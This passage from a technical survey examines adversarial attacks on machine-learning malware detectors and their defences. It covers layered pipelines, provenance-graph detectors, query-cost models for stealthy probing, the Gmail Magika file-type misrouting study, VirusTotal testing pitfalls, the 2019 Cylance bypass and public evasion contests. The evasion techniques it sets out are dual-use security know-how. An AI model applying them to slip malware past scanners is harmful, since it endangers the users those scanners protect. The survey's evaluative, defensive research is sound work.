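The standard version was the most robust in almost every test, but it took at least four seconds per file on average, because nearly every harmless program went through the emulator. The team also built faster versions in which the static model can clear a file that it classifies as harmless with high confidence, so an attack that gets a low enough score from the static model never reaches the behaviour layer. In the version that was fastest to train, the behaviour layer had learned from only 3,373 reports, compared with 67,611 in the standard version. This version still caught about 96% of ordinary malware at a false positive rate of about 1%,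 but its behaviour layer stopped almost none of the attacks that reached it.

None of the four attackers tried to fool the behaviour layer. The team partly justifies this by saying that the layer rarely stops files that evade the static model. That describes the version with little training data better than the standard one, where the layer did contribute. An attack like *Tarallo*, which targets behavioural detectors, might have been more effective. The experiment also excluded files that the analysis tools couldn't process, and it had no human analysts.

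No attacker searched for files that beat the complete pipeline, either. Emulation takes about 8 seconds per file, so 500 queries for each of 700 files would take about 33 days of computing for one attack on one version. The team instead prepared the files against the first layers and then submitted them to the whole system. They acknowledge that an attacker who optimised against the whole system should do at least as well, so their measurements probably overstate its robustness.

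A test with a fixed list of alterations is weaker still. *Hardware-Assisted Multi-Stage Ransomware Detection with Adaptive Machine Learning* (2026) describes a detector that combines static analysis with traces from the processor, and reports 88.3% accuracy on altered samples, 4.1 points lower than on unaltered ones. The researchers used five preset kinds of alteration, such as reordering independent system calls, and had trained the static part to withstand this sort of change. The small drop shows that the detector handles familiar alterations, but an attacker who adapts to it may do better.

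### Rules that catch every altered file

A defender who knows how an attack works can write a rule for its traces. The team behind *PhantomCall*, which adds functions to Windows malware, tested such rules on more than 11,000 altered files that had already evaded a static model, and on 6,867 harmless programs. They also tested a variant of the attack in which the added functions call one another:

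| Rule | Original attack caught | Variant caught | Harmless programs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executable code outside the usual section | 100% | 100% | 9.5% |
| The same, and no function there calls another | 99.9% | 10.5% | 0.1% |
| File above a set size | 25.0% | 24.1% | 11.3% |
| Any of these | 100% | 100% | 17.4% |

Two of the rules catch every altered file, but their false positive rates make them very hard to use. Suppose a company receives a million new programs, of which 1,000 carry this attack. The first rule flags all 1,000 and 9.5% of the other 999,000, which is about 94,900 harmless programs, so about one alarm in 96 is real. If an analyst needs five minutes for each alarm, checking them all takes about 8,000 hours. With the combined rule in the last row, one alarm in 175 is real.

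The second rule is much better against the original attack. It would catch 999 altered files and flag 999 harmless ones, so half of its alarms would be real. Against the variant, it would catch only 105 altered files and still flag 999 harmless ones.

However, the variant that links the added functions evades the models less often. Against SAFE+GNN at a false positive rate of 1%, linking them reduced the attack's success from 85% to 51%. Against the other two models, success fell by at most 5.5 percentage points. The rule's 10.5% detection rate is an average over all three models, but if it also holds for SAFE+GNN, about 45% of the variant's files would get past both the model and the rule (0.507 × 0.895). With the original attack, fewer than one file in a thousand would get past both. The rule therefore still helps after the attacker adapts, because it forces the attacker to use a version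 that the model detects more often.

The first rule could also be useful if it only selected which programs to send to an emulator. It would select about 96,000 of the million. At 8 seconds each, emulating those would take 9 days of computing, compared with 94 days for the full million. This would work only if the emulator layer then recognised the malware.

The *PhantomCall* team also tried adversarial fine-tuning, which means training a model further on altered malware with the correct label. They reset each model to a false positive rate of 1% and repeated the attack:

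| Detector | Evasion before fine-tuning | Evasion after |
|---|---|---|
| MalConv | 99.9% | 81.0% |
| MalGraph | 97.1% | 82.7% |
| SAFE+GNN | 85.0% | 26.3% |

Against MalConv and MalGraph, the attacker also had to change two to three times as many places in each program and produced evasive files about three to four times more slowly. SAFE+GNN improved most, but the files that still evaded it took no more effort to produce than before. The test covers only this attack, so it does not show whether the retrained models would resist a different one.

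### Detectors that watch activity on the machine

Some detectors record activity on a computer, including which processes start others, which files they read and where they connect. The detectors link these events in a *provenance graph* and look for unusual patterns. Mukherjee, Wiedemeier and colleagues (2023) present ProvNinja in *Evading Provenance-Based ML Detectors with Adversarial System Actions*. ProvNinja replaces rare steps in an attack with steps that are common in normal use. The researchers trained detectors on 13 months of activity from 86 computers and attacked five of them, one at a time. The tests did not include a file scanner, signatures or an analyst alongside the detector.

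Success depended heavily on what the attacker knew. Before any changes, most detectors caught about 90% or more of the attack activity. Random substitutions left the average detection rate at 94% and made some detectors more likely to raise an alarm. With ProvNinja, an attacker who had only public data about normal activity reduced detection to 71%. An attacker who could query the detector reduced it to 41%, and one with full knowledge of the model reduced it to 34%.

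These rates come from altered activity graphs, though the researchers also turned some of the planned changes into real actions. To make that practical, ProvNinja rejects steps that would open a visible window, use a lot of computing power or make conspicuous network connections. These filters are a sensible way to avoid detection by other layers, but the detection rates don't account for a user or a second monitor that might still notice something.

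Newer detectors assess each process or file by its surroundings, so using common steps may not be enough to fool them. In *A Context is Worth a Thousand Lies*, Nasr, Rastogi and Tabiban found ProvNinja's published code incomplete and wrote their own version, which didn't reduce detection. This result may be due to their version as much as to the original method. Another older approach, which attaches randomly chosen activity to the malicious items, raised the average detection rate of a detector called Flash from 72% to 85%.

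Their own tool, Contorter, finds a harmless item that resembles the malicious one and copies its connections. Across four detectors, it lowered the detection rate for malicious items by an average of 59 percentage points when the attacker knew the detector. When the attacker didn't know it, the paper reports a drop of 41 points, although the averages in its results table give 38.

The results behind those averages vary widely. On one group of recordings, Contorter barely affected the detector Threatrace, which still caught 72% of the malicious items. But Threatrace also flagged 63% of the harmless ones, so its resistance would be of little use to a company. The attack on Flash added an average of about 134,000 connections to each recorded dataset. An attacker would have to perform the corresponding actions on a live machine, where so much extra activity might slow the computer or alert another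 monitor.

### The price of a query

Many of these attacks depend on trial and error. OBELISK's attackers could send up to 500 queries per file to a copy of a model, where nobody would notice. ProvNinja's developers argue that attackers can experiment on a copy because vendors ship trained models to customers' devices. An attacker without a copy has to probe the real system. Nasr, Rastogi and Tabiban assume that such an attacker can't usefully query an activity detector, because the answer comes as an alert that the analyst can also see.

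Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, point out that researchers usually count every query equally. In a security system, a query that the detector flags can lead to a suspended account or a blocked address, while one that passes costs almost nothing. They propose measuring an attack by

cost = Q_total × c₀ + Q_flagged × c_flagged,

where Q_total is the number of queries, Q_flagged is the number that the detector flags, c₀ is the basic cost of any query and c_flagged is the extra cost of a flagged one.

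They tested existing attacks that receive only a label from the model, and between 50% and 84% of the queries were flagged. The most efficient attack, RayS, typically needed 328 queries, of which 244 were flagged. If every query counts as 1 unit and each flagged query adds another 100, the total is 328 + 24,400, or about 24,700 units.

Debenedetti and colleagues then designed versions of the attacks that make fewer flagged queries but more unflagged ones. For RayS, this cut flagged queries by a factor of 2.1 to 2.5 and multiplied unflagged ones by 2.1 to 3.4. At the middle of these ranges, the attack would make about 106 flagged and 235 unflagged queries. The total rises only from 328 to 341, and the cost falls to about 10,900 units. If a service closed an account after ten flagged queries, the attacker would need 11 accounts instead of 25.

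For other attacks the trade-off was much worse. One version reduced flagged queries by a factor of only 1.5 to 1.8 and needed 350 to 1,400 times as many unflagged ones. Debenedetti and colleagues consider this worthwhile only if one flagged query is as bad for the attacker as about 1,000 unflagged ones. *Rewriting the Budget* (2025) criticises earlier stealthy attacks for sending millions of unflagged queries for every hundred flagged ones, and develops attacks that minimise the total number of queries when each flagged query counts as a given number of unflagged ones. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024) doubts that even the reduced numbers are low enough, since a few hundred flagged queries are more than enough to alert a defender.

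A defender can also examine queries together instead of one by one. An attacker who searches by trial and error submits many slightly different versions of the same file. A service that keeps a fingerprint of each submission could look for groups of similar files, even if the attacker spreads them over several accounts. This would also expose unflagged queries, so an attacker who sends thousands of them to avoid a few alarms could become easier to notice. It would produce false alarms too, because software developers submit many nearly identical versions of harmless programs.

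Debenedetti and colleagues tested their method on image classifiers, including a commercial detector of unsuitable images, where it reduced flagged queries by a factor of 2.2. Malware is probably harder to test this way, because each trial version has to be a valid program and a pipeline with an emulator may take several seconds to return a result. The cost formula also leaves out the signature that a security company could write from a flagged sample.

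## A case study from inside a deployed system: Gmail's attachment scanning

Researchers built the layered systems in the previous section themselves, so they could remove a layer or submit a file hundreds of times. Nasr and colleagues attacked Gmail's attachment scanner, which protects real users, with permission from the Gmail team. Their study, published in October 2025, follows an attack from a few changed bytes in a laboratory to a malicious PDF in a Gmail inbox. Seven of the ten authors had helped build the model under attack, so this was not an outside test. Google has since put the study's defence into production.

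### How Gmail chooses a scanner

Gmail first compares an attachment with signatures of known malware. It then identifies the file's type, such as PDF or Office document, and passes the file to a scanner specialised for that type. *Magika* (Fratantonio, Invernizzi and colleagues, 2024) explains that specialised scanners need too much computing power to run on every file.

Identifying a file's type is hard because anyone can rename a PDF or delete its ".pdf" extension. Older tools search the file's content for patterns written by hand, but tiny edits can defeat them. In one example from Fratantonio and colleagues, a standard tool recognised a line of JavaScript only after they deleted the spaces around an equals sign.

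Google developed the neural network Magika to replace such patterns. It reads 512 bytes each from the beginning, middle and end of a file, and gives each of 113 file types a probability. If no type reaches its threshold, Magika returns a generic label for plain text or unknown data. It takes about 6 milliseconds per file when processing many at once, regardless of file size, because it reads only these 1,536 bytes. On a test set with almost equal numbers of each type, its average F1 score, which penalises both missed files and wrong identifications, was 99%. The best older tool scored 88%, counting only the types it supported.

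The model also improved Gmail's security in ordinary use. According to *Magika* (2024), Google's announcement of the open release, the more accurate labels let Google scan 11% more files with its specialised document scanners and reduced the share of unidentified files to 3%. Fratantonio and colleagues estimate that the model sends several million files a day to Office scanners that would not otherwise have examined them. The old rules left those files unscanned even without an adversarial attack, so Magika's weaknesses don't imply that Gmail was safer before.

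Gmail doesn't rely on Magika alone to choose a scanner. Nasr and colleagues found that Gmail immediately refused a file named sample.exe, and that it appeared to send a malicious PDF with a .pdf extension to the PDF scanner regardless of Magika's classification. The classification seems to have mattered mainly when the file's name didn't determine how Gmail handled it.

### What a wrong label costs

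An attacker who misroutes a file doesn't have to fool the scanner that was designed to catch it. Suppose a PDF scanner catches 99% of malicious PDFs, while a scanner for text files catches 5% of them. If the attacker gets 90% of the PDFs labelled as text, the share that the service catches is

0.1 × 0.99 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.144, or about 14%.

Improving the PDF scanner from 99% to 99.9% would raise this only from 14.4% to 14.5%. The attacker also needs no knowledge of the PDF scanner, which Google keeps private. And because the edits that change the file-type label don't depend on what makes the file malicious, the attacker can reuse the method to hide other malicious programs.

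The loss is smaller if other scanners examine the file too. Bursztein, in *How AI helps keeping Gmail inboxes malware free*, describes a system in which several scanners report to a "decision engine" that combines their results. He gives a breakdown of the malicious Office documents that Gmail detected in 2021:

| Detected by | Share |
|---|---|
| The specialised AI document scanner only | 36% |
| That scanner and others | 52% |
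| Other scanners only | 12% |

If these documents had never reached the specialised scanner but all the other scanners had still run, Gmail would have missed about 36% of them. This loss is serious, though much smaller than in the invented example. It could be larger if some of the other scanners also depend on the file-type label. The figures cover Office documents rather than PDFs, and they leave out malicious files that every scanner missed.

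### From five bytes to one email

Nasr and colleagues ran three tests. Each was closer to a real attack than the one before, but used fewer files:

| Test | Files | Condition for success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any byte may change | 1,130, ten of each type | Magika gives the wrong type | About 90% with 5 changed bytes |
| The file must stay valid | Files in seven common formats | Magika gives the wrong type and the format is intact | 90% with at most 13 changed bytes |
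| Live service | One malicious PDF | Gmail delivers the file | Delivered |

The first two tests used a copy of the released model, with full access to its internals. The attack used gradients to find the bytes with the most influence on the label. For more than half of the binary files, it had to change fewer than three bytes. Five bytes are a tiny part of a file of several megabytes, but they are 0.3% of the 1,536 bytes that Magika reads, a more ordinary size for an adversarial change.

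The first test measures only evasion. Its edits could overwrite the opening characters that identify the file as a PDF, and then the file might not open.

The 1,130 files apparently weren't malicious, although Nasr and colleagues call them that. They came from Magika's test set, from which Fratantonio and colleagues had excluded every VirusTotal file that any antivirus engine flagged, because malware is more likely to disguise its type. This may not change the result much, since Magika identifies a file's format, not whether it is malicious. But because of those disguises, the rate for real malware could be higher or lower. The average also gives a plain-text spreadsheet the same weight as a Word document, although attackers use some formats more than others. Bursztein estimates that Office documents made up 54% of the malware aimed at Gmail users at the end of 2019.

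The second test covered PDFs, ZIP archives, Word and Excel documents, Linux programs, PNG images and JavaScript. The researchers edited only parts of each file that should not affect how it works, such as comments. With no limit on the number of edits, they changed Magika's output for every file, and Office documents needed the most edits. If they used all the files of these types from the main set, the test covered 70 files, ten per format. Ten successes out of ten would be compatible with a true success rate as low as 69% for each format, at the 95% confidence level.

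The edits were meant to preserve the files' function by changing only content that a program reading the file should ignore. The researchers confirmed malicious behaviour only for the files in the Gmail demonstration, which they ran in isolated environments. Edits that look harmless can still need testing, since *PhantomCall* broke Windows malware by moving some appended data.

The 90% success rate in the abstract of Nasr and colleagues' paper was measured against the released model in a laboratory. The evidence from Gmail itself is one delivered file. The abstract mentions the rate and the delivery through Gmail in the same sentence, so a reader could easily take 90% as the success rate against Gmail.

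### What the delivered PDF shows

For the live test, the researchers chose a malicious PDF that popular antivirus scanners did not detect, so that Gmail's signatures would be unlikely to stop it. They altered it so that neither Magika nor older file-type tools identified it as a PDF. They also had to remove the .pdf extension, which would have made Gmail send the file to the PDF scanner anyway. Gmail delivered the message to a second account they controlled, and the PDF viewer on Ubuntu 22, a version of Linux, opened the file. The attack depends on Ubuntu and Gmail using different methods to identify files, so the same attachment could count as a PDF on Ubuntu but not in Gmail.

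This is stronger evidence that the file can get through Gmail than a test on a copy of the system would be. The file got past every check Gmail applied to that message, including any the researchers didn't know about.

It is weaker evidence that misrouting was the reason. The researchers report no result for the same PDF without the alterations. Other antivirus products had already missed this sample, so Gmail's PDF scanner might have missed it too, in which case the attack on Magika achieved nothing. Sending three more versions of the file would have helped to separate the possible explanations:

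| Version of the PDF | If Gmail blocks it | If Gmail delivers it |
|---|---|---|
| Original, with its extension | Gmail can detect this sample | The sample needed no disguise |
| Original, without its extension | Removing the extension is not enough | Removing the extension is enough |
| No extension, and altered to fool only the older tools | Fooling the older tools is not enough | Fooling Magika was unnecessary |

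If Gmail had blocked all three and delivered only the version that also fooled Magika, misrouting would be the obvious explanation. Repeating the comparison with 20 or 30 different PDFs would also help estimate the success rate, since a single success is compatible with any true rate from 2.5% to 100%.

Starting from a sample that antivirus products miss is reasonable. Bursztein reports that 63% of the malicious documents Gmail blocks differ from one day to the next, so attackers regularly send files for which no signature exists yet. But this choice means the experiment doesn't measure how often the signature scan would stop a disguised file. The result might also have been different for a company that had switched on Gmail's optional sandbox, provided the sandbox recognised the attachment as a PDF and opened it.

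The attacker also needs the recipient to open the file. Windows normally uses the extension to decide which program opens a file, so a Windows user who clicked on this attachment would have to pick a program or add the extension back. Nasr and colleagues suggest that an attacker could persuade the victim to do this, but they didn't test it with users, and some people would give up or become suspicious.

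A malicious PDF may work only in one particular reader, so opening the file doesn't guarantee that it does harm. The isolated test showed that the sample could do harm in some environment, and the Ubuntu test showed that the disguised file would open in Ubuntu. Together, the tests establish the fourth stage only if the sample's malicious behaviour also works in Ubuntu's viewer.

### What the open release gave attackers

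Nasr and colleagues note that the production version of Magika differs from the public one "as a result of our experiments", which implies that Gmail had previously used essentially the public model. An attacker could therefore have prepared a file in private, with full knowledge of the target, and contacted Gmail only to send the finished attachment. This would have largely avoided the problem of flagged queries described in the previous section.

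Fratantonio and colleagues had warned in their own paper that attackers could use the open model to find small changes that produce a wrong label, although doing so automatically while keeping the file usable "may be non-trivial". The test on seven formats suggests that this was not very difficult, at least for people who know file formats well.

Publishing a model similar to the private one can also help attackers, even if it isn't identical. Hong, Carlini and Kurakin (2022), in *Publishing Efficient On-device Models Increases Adversarial Vulnerability*, studied what happens when companies keep a large model private but release a smaller version for phones. Across 19 neural networks, the private model was up to 100 times more vulnerable to attackers who used the released version. The vulnerability increased with the similarity between the two models. Gmail's original arrangement was the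 extreme case, since its two models were apparently the same.

Google released the model so that other software could identify files more accurately and researchers would have a reliable tool. Google's *Announcing Magika 1.0* (2025) reports that the model had more than a million downloads a month by November 2025. Secrecy alone would not have fully protected Gmail, because a determined attacker could collect files from similar sources and train a substitute. Nasr and colleagues looked for a compromise in which Google continues to publish a model but runs a different one in Gmail.

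### Defences that more substitutes defeat

The researchers tested this idea on the same 1,130 files as before. They assumed that the attacker doesn't have the private model and must rely on a transfer attack, but knows the public design and training method and can collect similar data to train substitute models.

The simplest defence is to retrain the model from a different random starting point and keep the new version private. An attacker who trained one substitute model and changed 10 bytes then succeeded on 35% of files, compared with at least 90% for an attacker who had the private model itself. But an attacker who trains many substitutes can look for a change that fools all of them, which is more likely to exploit a weakness that all models of this kind share. As the number of substitutes grew, the success rate approached that of an attack using the private model itself.

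A private model with a different architecture was harder to fool using a single substitute model, but the attacker again did better with a larger and more varied collection of substitutes. The researchers also tried having the private model read slightly different parts of the file, at positions unknown to the attacker. This considerably reduced the attack's success rate, but training up to 4,096 substitutes with different positions raised it above 90%.

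Magika is a small model, but Fratantonio and colleagues still needed almost seven days to train it on one high-end consumer graphics card. At that rate, training 4,096 models would take about 77 years on a single card. If one pass through the data were enough instead of their 30, the total would fall to about two and a half years, and an attacker who rented 100 cards could finish in under ten days. A well-funded group could do this, though it would be excessive for ordinary spam.

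An attacker who can see the model's labels could reduce the work by sending test files and using the labels to infer which parts of a file the model reads. Someone who emails a file through Gmail usually learns only whether it arrives, so this method would be slower there.

Training on altered files, known as adversarial training, had a different problem. The model resisted changes up to the size used in training, but beyond that size the attack succeeded almost every time. Preparing for larger changes made the model worse at its normal job:

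| Largest change used in training | Accuracy on unaltered files |
|---|---|
| None | 99% |
| 10 bytes | 97% |
| 15 bytes | Below 90% |

At 300 billion attachments a week, a drop in accuracy from 99% to 97% would add about 6 billion wrong labels, if real attachments were as hard to identify as the test files. Most of the mislabeled files would be harmless, but any of them could be sent to an unsuitable scanner, even without an attacker.

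The team also tested *similarity unpairing*, a defence that Hong and colleagues had proposed. It changes the public model rather than the private one. The defender trains the public model further to minimise

classification error + λ × similarity between the two models' gradients,

where λ sets how much the second term matters. The public model stays accurate, but the changes that would most effectively fool it are no longer the ones that would fool the private model. This reduced the success of a simple transfer attack and hardly affected accuracy. An attacker who knew about the defence could apply the same training to make further substitutes, and the number of bytes needed for a 90% success rate then fell sharply.

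### A secret key in front of the model

The defence that Google adopted scrambles the file's bytes with a secret key before they reach the model. It divides the 1,536 bytes into 96 blocks of 16 and applies one round of AES, a standard encryption method that uses at least ten rounds, to each block. The private model is trained on the scrambled bytes.

Full encryption would make the bytes look random and leave the model with nothing to learn. In a standard AES round, changing one byte of a block affects four bytes of the output, and after two rounds it affects all 16. One round therefore preserves some of the file's regularities, and the researchers found that accuracy fell significantly as they added rounds.

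The scrambling also treats each block separately, so two PDFs that begin with the same 16 bytes still begin with the same scrambled bytes, which the model can learn to recognise. When the researchers made each block depend on the ones before it, accuracy fell sharply, probably because one early difference between two files then changed every block after it.

An attacker without the key can train substitute models only on bytes scrambled differently. Even with 512 substitutes, each trained with its own key, changing 50 bytes fooled the private model only about 20% of the time. The scrambling adds less than a microsecond per file.

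Some of the drop from 90% success at 13 bytes to 20% at 50 comes from running a private model rather than from the key, because the attacker had the target model itself in the 13-byte test but only substitutes in the 50-byte test. Still, a large collection of substitutes nearly cancelled the benefit of plain retraining, so the key probably accounts for most of the improvement against an attacker with that much computing power.

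The 50-byte limit is more doubtful, because an attacker could change more bytes than that. Nasr and colleagues estimate that most common binary formats have room for over 1,000 freely chosen bytes within their first 2,048. They acknowledge that even random changes can fool the defended model if there are enough of them. Almost any classifier will fail if someone replaces enough of its input, so this weakness is not specific to the key. But Gmail could better judge its remaining risk from a success rate measured at the number of changes that real formats allow.

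The key also offers no protection if it leaks, and a persistent attacker could try to find a working change by sending many files to the live service. This search needs no substitute model or gradients, but it would expose the attacker to the monitoring and account closures that make repeated queries difficult.

Another possible defense is to send a doubtful file to several scanners. Fratantonio and colleagues suggest that when a file is valid in more than one format, users of Magika could examine several of the most likely types. This might also catch a disguised PDF if "PDF" remained the second or third most likely label. However, it would require more scanning, and an attacker could respond by pushing the correct type further down the list.

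Google has deployed the keyed defence in Gmail. Nasr and colleagues report that none of their attacks still works against the live system. They did not target real users, and they published the code for the defence but not for the attack.

The 5-byte and 13-byte results describe an older version of the public model. Google's November 2025 release recognises more than 200 file types. The project's page, Google's *Magika*, reports that Gmail still uses the model to route files and that the malware-sharing service abuse.ch has also integrated it. A company that uses the public model to choose between malware scanners doesn't have Gmail's secret key. Unless the company trains its own private version, an attacker can still download the exact model it uses and prepare files against it.

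## Outside tests of commercial products and public competitions

Few researchers get the permission that Google gave for the Gmail study. Others test commercial products without the vendor's help, usually by uploading files to a scanning service or installing the product on their own machines.

### What a scanning service measures

VirusTotal scans each uploaded file with more than 70 antivirus engines and reports each engine's result. A researcher can upload a malicious file before and after altering it, then count the engines that flag each version. This method costs little and covers many detectors whose designs are secret.

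An engine on VirusTotal may behave differently from the product a customer installs. VirusTotal's *Why don't you have statistics comparing antivirus performance?* calls it a bad idea to compare antivirus products using the service's results. The engines are command-line versions, which may lack the desktop product's behaviour analysis and firewall. Some come from products that protect a company's network, where vendors can tolerate more false alarms. Elsewhere, VirusTotal explains that vendors often give the service stronger settings, cloud checks or trial signatures that customers don't have. Behaviour monitoring on a real computer might therefore stop a file that every engine misses, and the version on sale might miss a file that its engine on VirusTotal flags.

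The largest gap seems to be in behaviour analysis. For *Measuring and Explaining the Effects of Android App Transformations*, Meng, Wang and colleagues (2025) uploaded about 179,000 altered versions of 23,184 Android apps. Some loaded their malicious part only while running, and just one engine identified these during seven days of tracking.

Uploading a file to VirusTotal also reveals it to the vendors whose products it is meant to evade. According to VirusTotal's *How it works*, participating vendors see the results and use them to improve their products, and paying customers may receive the file. VirusTotal also forwards malware to the antivirus companies that failed to detect it. The service has a private mode, but according to VirusTotal's *Private Scanning*, private reports contain no antivirus verdicts.

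### Why a re-signed copy is needed

Scano and colleagues uploaded 100 malicious Android apps, then used their attack, DroidBreaker, to reduce the number of engines that flagged each one, using at most ten queries per app. On average, 27% of about 70 engines flagged each original app, and 13% flagged its altered version.

Part of the drop comes from re-signing the app rather than from the edits. An attacker has to sign the rebuilt app without the original developer's key, and the new signature changes the file's hash, a short fingerprint computed from its entire contents. An engine that recognises known malware by its hash then no longer finds a match, even if the app's code is unchanged.

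Scano and colleagues measured this effect by also uploading copies that they had only re-signed, and 22% of engines flagged those. Re-signing therefore accounts for 5 points of the 14-percentage-point drop, and the edits account for the other 9. Compared with the re-signed copies, DroidBreaker reduced detections by about 40% rather than half.

The control matters even more for some families of malware:

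| Family | Engines that flagged the original | Re-signed copy | Altered app | Detections lost to the edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dnotua | 19 | 14 | 6 | 8 |
| zdtad | 22 | 21 | 15 | 6 |
| joker | 23 | 14 | 8 | 6 |
| firead | 17 | 15 | 8 | 7 |
| blacklister | 17 | 13 | 9 | 4 |
| gappusin | 18 | 16 | 12 | 4 |

DroidBreaker's edits removed six detections from joker and six from zdtad. Re-signing accounted for the rest of joker's 15 lost detections and zdtad's seven. Without the middle column, DroidBreaker would appear to work about twice as well on joker as on zdtad.

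Meng and colleagues found a similar effect on a much larger set of apps, where re-signing alone reduced detections by 24% to 25%. Removing the signature altogether reduced them by 31%, but Android doesn't normally install unsigned apps, so failing to flag one isn't dangerous. They attribute the drops largely to lists of known malware and to checks on the signing certificate. Re-signing changes both the hash and the certificate, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the hash, but it is still the right comparison for an Android attack because the attacker can't avoid either change.

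A second control would make random edits with the same number of queries, because an attack that tries ten versions of an app and keeps the best will find some improvement by luck. *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* (Košťál and Jureček, 2026) reviews two earlier Windows attacks that include this comparison. In one, a trained program cut the median number of engines that flagged a file from 54 of 65 to 26, but random edits cut it to 16. In the other, a trained program evaded commercial products 2.3% of the time on average, compared with 11.7% for random edits. Both programs had learned to fool a particular public model, and what they learned helped little against other detectors.

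The percentages also depend on which engines are counted. Meng and colleagues excluded 31 of the 97 engines in their reports because those engines returned "unsupported file type" more than 90% of the time. If some of the 70 engines in the DroidBreaker test can't analyze Android apps either, 27% understates how well the others detect the originals. A phone usually runs only one of these products, so results for individual products are more relevant to its owner than the average. Symantec's and Avast's mobile engines missed most of the altered apps, although VirusTotal's versions may differ from the installed ones. A few of the undetected apps may no longer work, since only 92% of DroidBreaker's apps passed the separate functionality test.

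### Files prepared against a public model

Košťál and Jureček used five existing attack tools to build a public collection of about 78,000 altered Windows malware files. When several tools succeeded in altering the same program, the researchers mostly kept the version that scored lowest on EMBER, a public malware model from 2018. In one half of the collection, 98% of the malware that EMBER had originally detected evaded it after alteration. In the other half, 92% did.

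Commercial products did much better. Košťál and Jureček submitted files to VirusTotal and separately examined ten products that the testing institute AV-TEST had rated highly. Most of the ten resisted well, though a few were weaker. Some of the full set of 70 engines fairly consistently missed files from most of the tools. The researchers withhold the vendors' names, partly because VirusTotal's engines may run with different settings from the products customers use.

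A 98% attack success rate against EMBER is therefore weak evidence of how the attack would perform against the products most people would choose. EMBER is also an easy target by current standards. It detected only 42% of the unaltered malware in the first half of the collection, while the 2024 model from Joyce and colleagues detected 98%. The same attack tools had little success against the newer model.

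However, the leading products resisted files prepared against *other* detectors. Košťál and Jureček mention that the developers of MalwareTotal, one of the five tools they tested, had earlier aimed it directly at two commercial products and reported evasion rates of 93% and 99%. Košťál and Jureček instead ran it against EMBER and the 2024 model, with a different packing program. The two results are compatible if the tool needs feedback from its target, so the new study doesn't show that leading products would resist an attacker who owns a copy of them.

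The study also did not test whether the modified programs still worked, although Košťál and Jureček acknowledge that the tools sometimes produce broken ones. One tool returned the same output for many different inputs and sometimes returned a file unchanged, and the researchers removed those cases. They also do not report a control that changes only the hash, so some of the weaker engines may have missed modified files only because the hashes no longer matched those of known files.

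### Installed products

A researcher who installs a product can query it without sending every trial to VirusTotal's partners. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested the static scanning of 11 antivirus products this way in *Breaking the Black Box*. They trained a separate model for each product to imitate its verdicts and predict which parts of a file they depended on. The models agreed with the products on 97% of files, and alterations guided by the predictions evaded the products 84% of the time on average.

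That is far more success than the generic tools had against leading products, though the two studies used different products and malware. The difference supports the view that feedback from the target matters more than the sophistication of the edits. Examining each file took about 67 queries and two seconds, which is very little effort on a local copy. But the 84% applies only to static scanning. Yang and colleagues note that real products also use cloud information, behavioural profiles and monitoring of running programs, any of which might stop a file that the scanner misses.

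*Mutate to Bypass* (2026) describes a test closer to ordinary use. The researchers installed commercial endpoint products, which monitor activity on a computer as well as scanning files, on virtual machines running three versions of Windows, and kept the default settings. A system built on a language model then made 30 attempts per target with each of three malicious programs. One program was already well known to security companies and another was newly written. Like re-signing, comparing these two helps separate a product's recognition of old malware from its response to the disguise. Default settings make the test easy to repeat, but a company's security team may choose stricter ones.

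### The Cylance bypass of 2019

In the best-known outside test of a product built around machine learning, two researchers at Skylight Cyber, an Australian security company, spent about a week analysing CylancePROTECT, an antivirus product owned by BlackBerry. They found that its model relied heavily on text inside a file and was strongly biased towards classifying a particular game as harmless. They could make the model classify malware as harmless by adding selected text to it. According to SearchSecurity's *Researchers fool Cylance AI antimalware with 'simple' bypass*, this worked for all ten of the most common malware programs of May 2019 and for almost 90% of a larger set of 384.

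The researchers chose Cylance partly because it was easy to download. They told SearchSecurity that they had also tried to get a CrowdStrike product, but found that harder. The case therefore doesn't show that Cylance was weaker than its competitors.

They published on 18 July 2019 without contacting BlackBerry first, because they didn't regard the weakness as a software vulnerability. Three days later, BlackBerry (2019) confirmed the problem but denied that the bypass was "universal", saying that it affected one component in certain circumstances and that the product also had memory protection and controls on scripts and devices. In BlackBerry's own tests, the bypass had a 50% success rate, according to the CERT Coordination Center's *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019), a public warning from a US group that tracks software flaws.

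The two sides were partly arguing about different stages. The researchers measured how often files evaded the model, while BlackBerry listed other protections that the files would still have to get past. But listing those layers doesn't show that any of them would have caught these files. Even at a 50% evasion rate, an attacker with several malicious programs would soon find one that worked.

BlackBerry's fix added checks for manipulated features, changed the model so that a few features could no longer dominate the score, and removed the features that were easiest to manipulate. The company had already applied the fix to its cloud scoring and planned to update customers' computers within days.

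The CERT Coordination Center expected the fix to stop the published text from working and to make similar attacks harder to find. But it doubted that the fix would stop all such attacks, because attackers could "almost certainly" still manipulate the remaining features enough to succeed. Its evidence came mainly from other uses of neural networks, such as face recognition, and it knew of no public evidence about whether files were harder to manipulate than the inputs in those uses.

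In September, BlackBerry's *Bypass Remediation Independently Validated* (2019) reported that SE Labs, an outside testing company, had tested the updated product against the original technique and some additional ones. The product detected every variation. This is better evidence than the vendor's own assurance, but BlackBerry had requested the test and gave neither the number of files nor the false alarm rate. The false alarm rate matters because a model can catch every altered file by also flagging too many harmless ones.

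### Evasion competitions

In August 2019, a month after the Cylance disclosure, the security company Endgame launched a public contest with the testing firm MRG Effitas and the sandbox maker VMRay. Entrants received 50 malicious Windows programs and full access to three static detectors, including a version of MalConv and a decision-tree model trained on EMBER's data. They earned a point for each detector that an altered program evaded, up to 150 in total, but only if the program still showed its original behaviour in the organisers' sandbox.

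Every entrant in the competition used the same malware and had to pass the same outside check, whereas each laboratory team had tested its own attack.

Microsoft and the security company CUJO AI ran the 2020 contest with the same two testing partners. Defenders first submitted their own detectors, which had to catch at least 90% of malware with a false positive rate of at most 1%. Attackers then submitted files without seeing inside the models, and the number of queries decided ties. The 2021 contest added phishing pages, which had to look the same in a browser after attackers altered them. In 2022 the organisers kept the phishing contest but replaced malware with face recognition.

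Successful entries in the malware contests relied more on knowledge of Windows programs than on gradients. Some teams added harmless content, and others wrapped the malicious program inside a new one. A wrapped program can pass the functionality check because it unpacks the original when it runs, but a product that monitors behaviour may then recognise the original. The contests were a good test of whether a program evaded detection and still worked, but not of whether it would get past other layers of defence or affect a real target.

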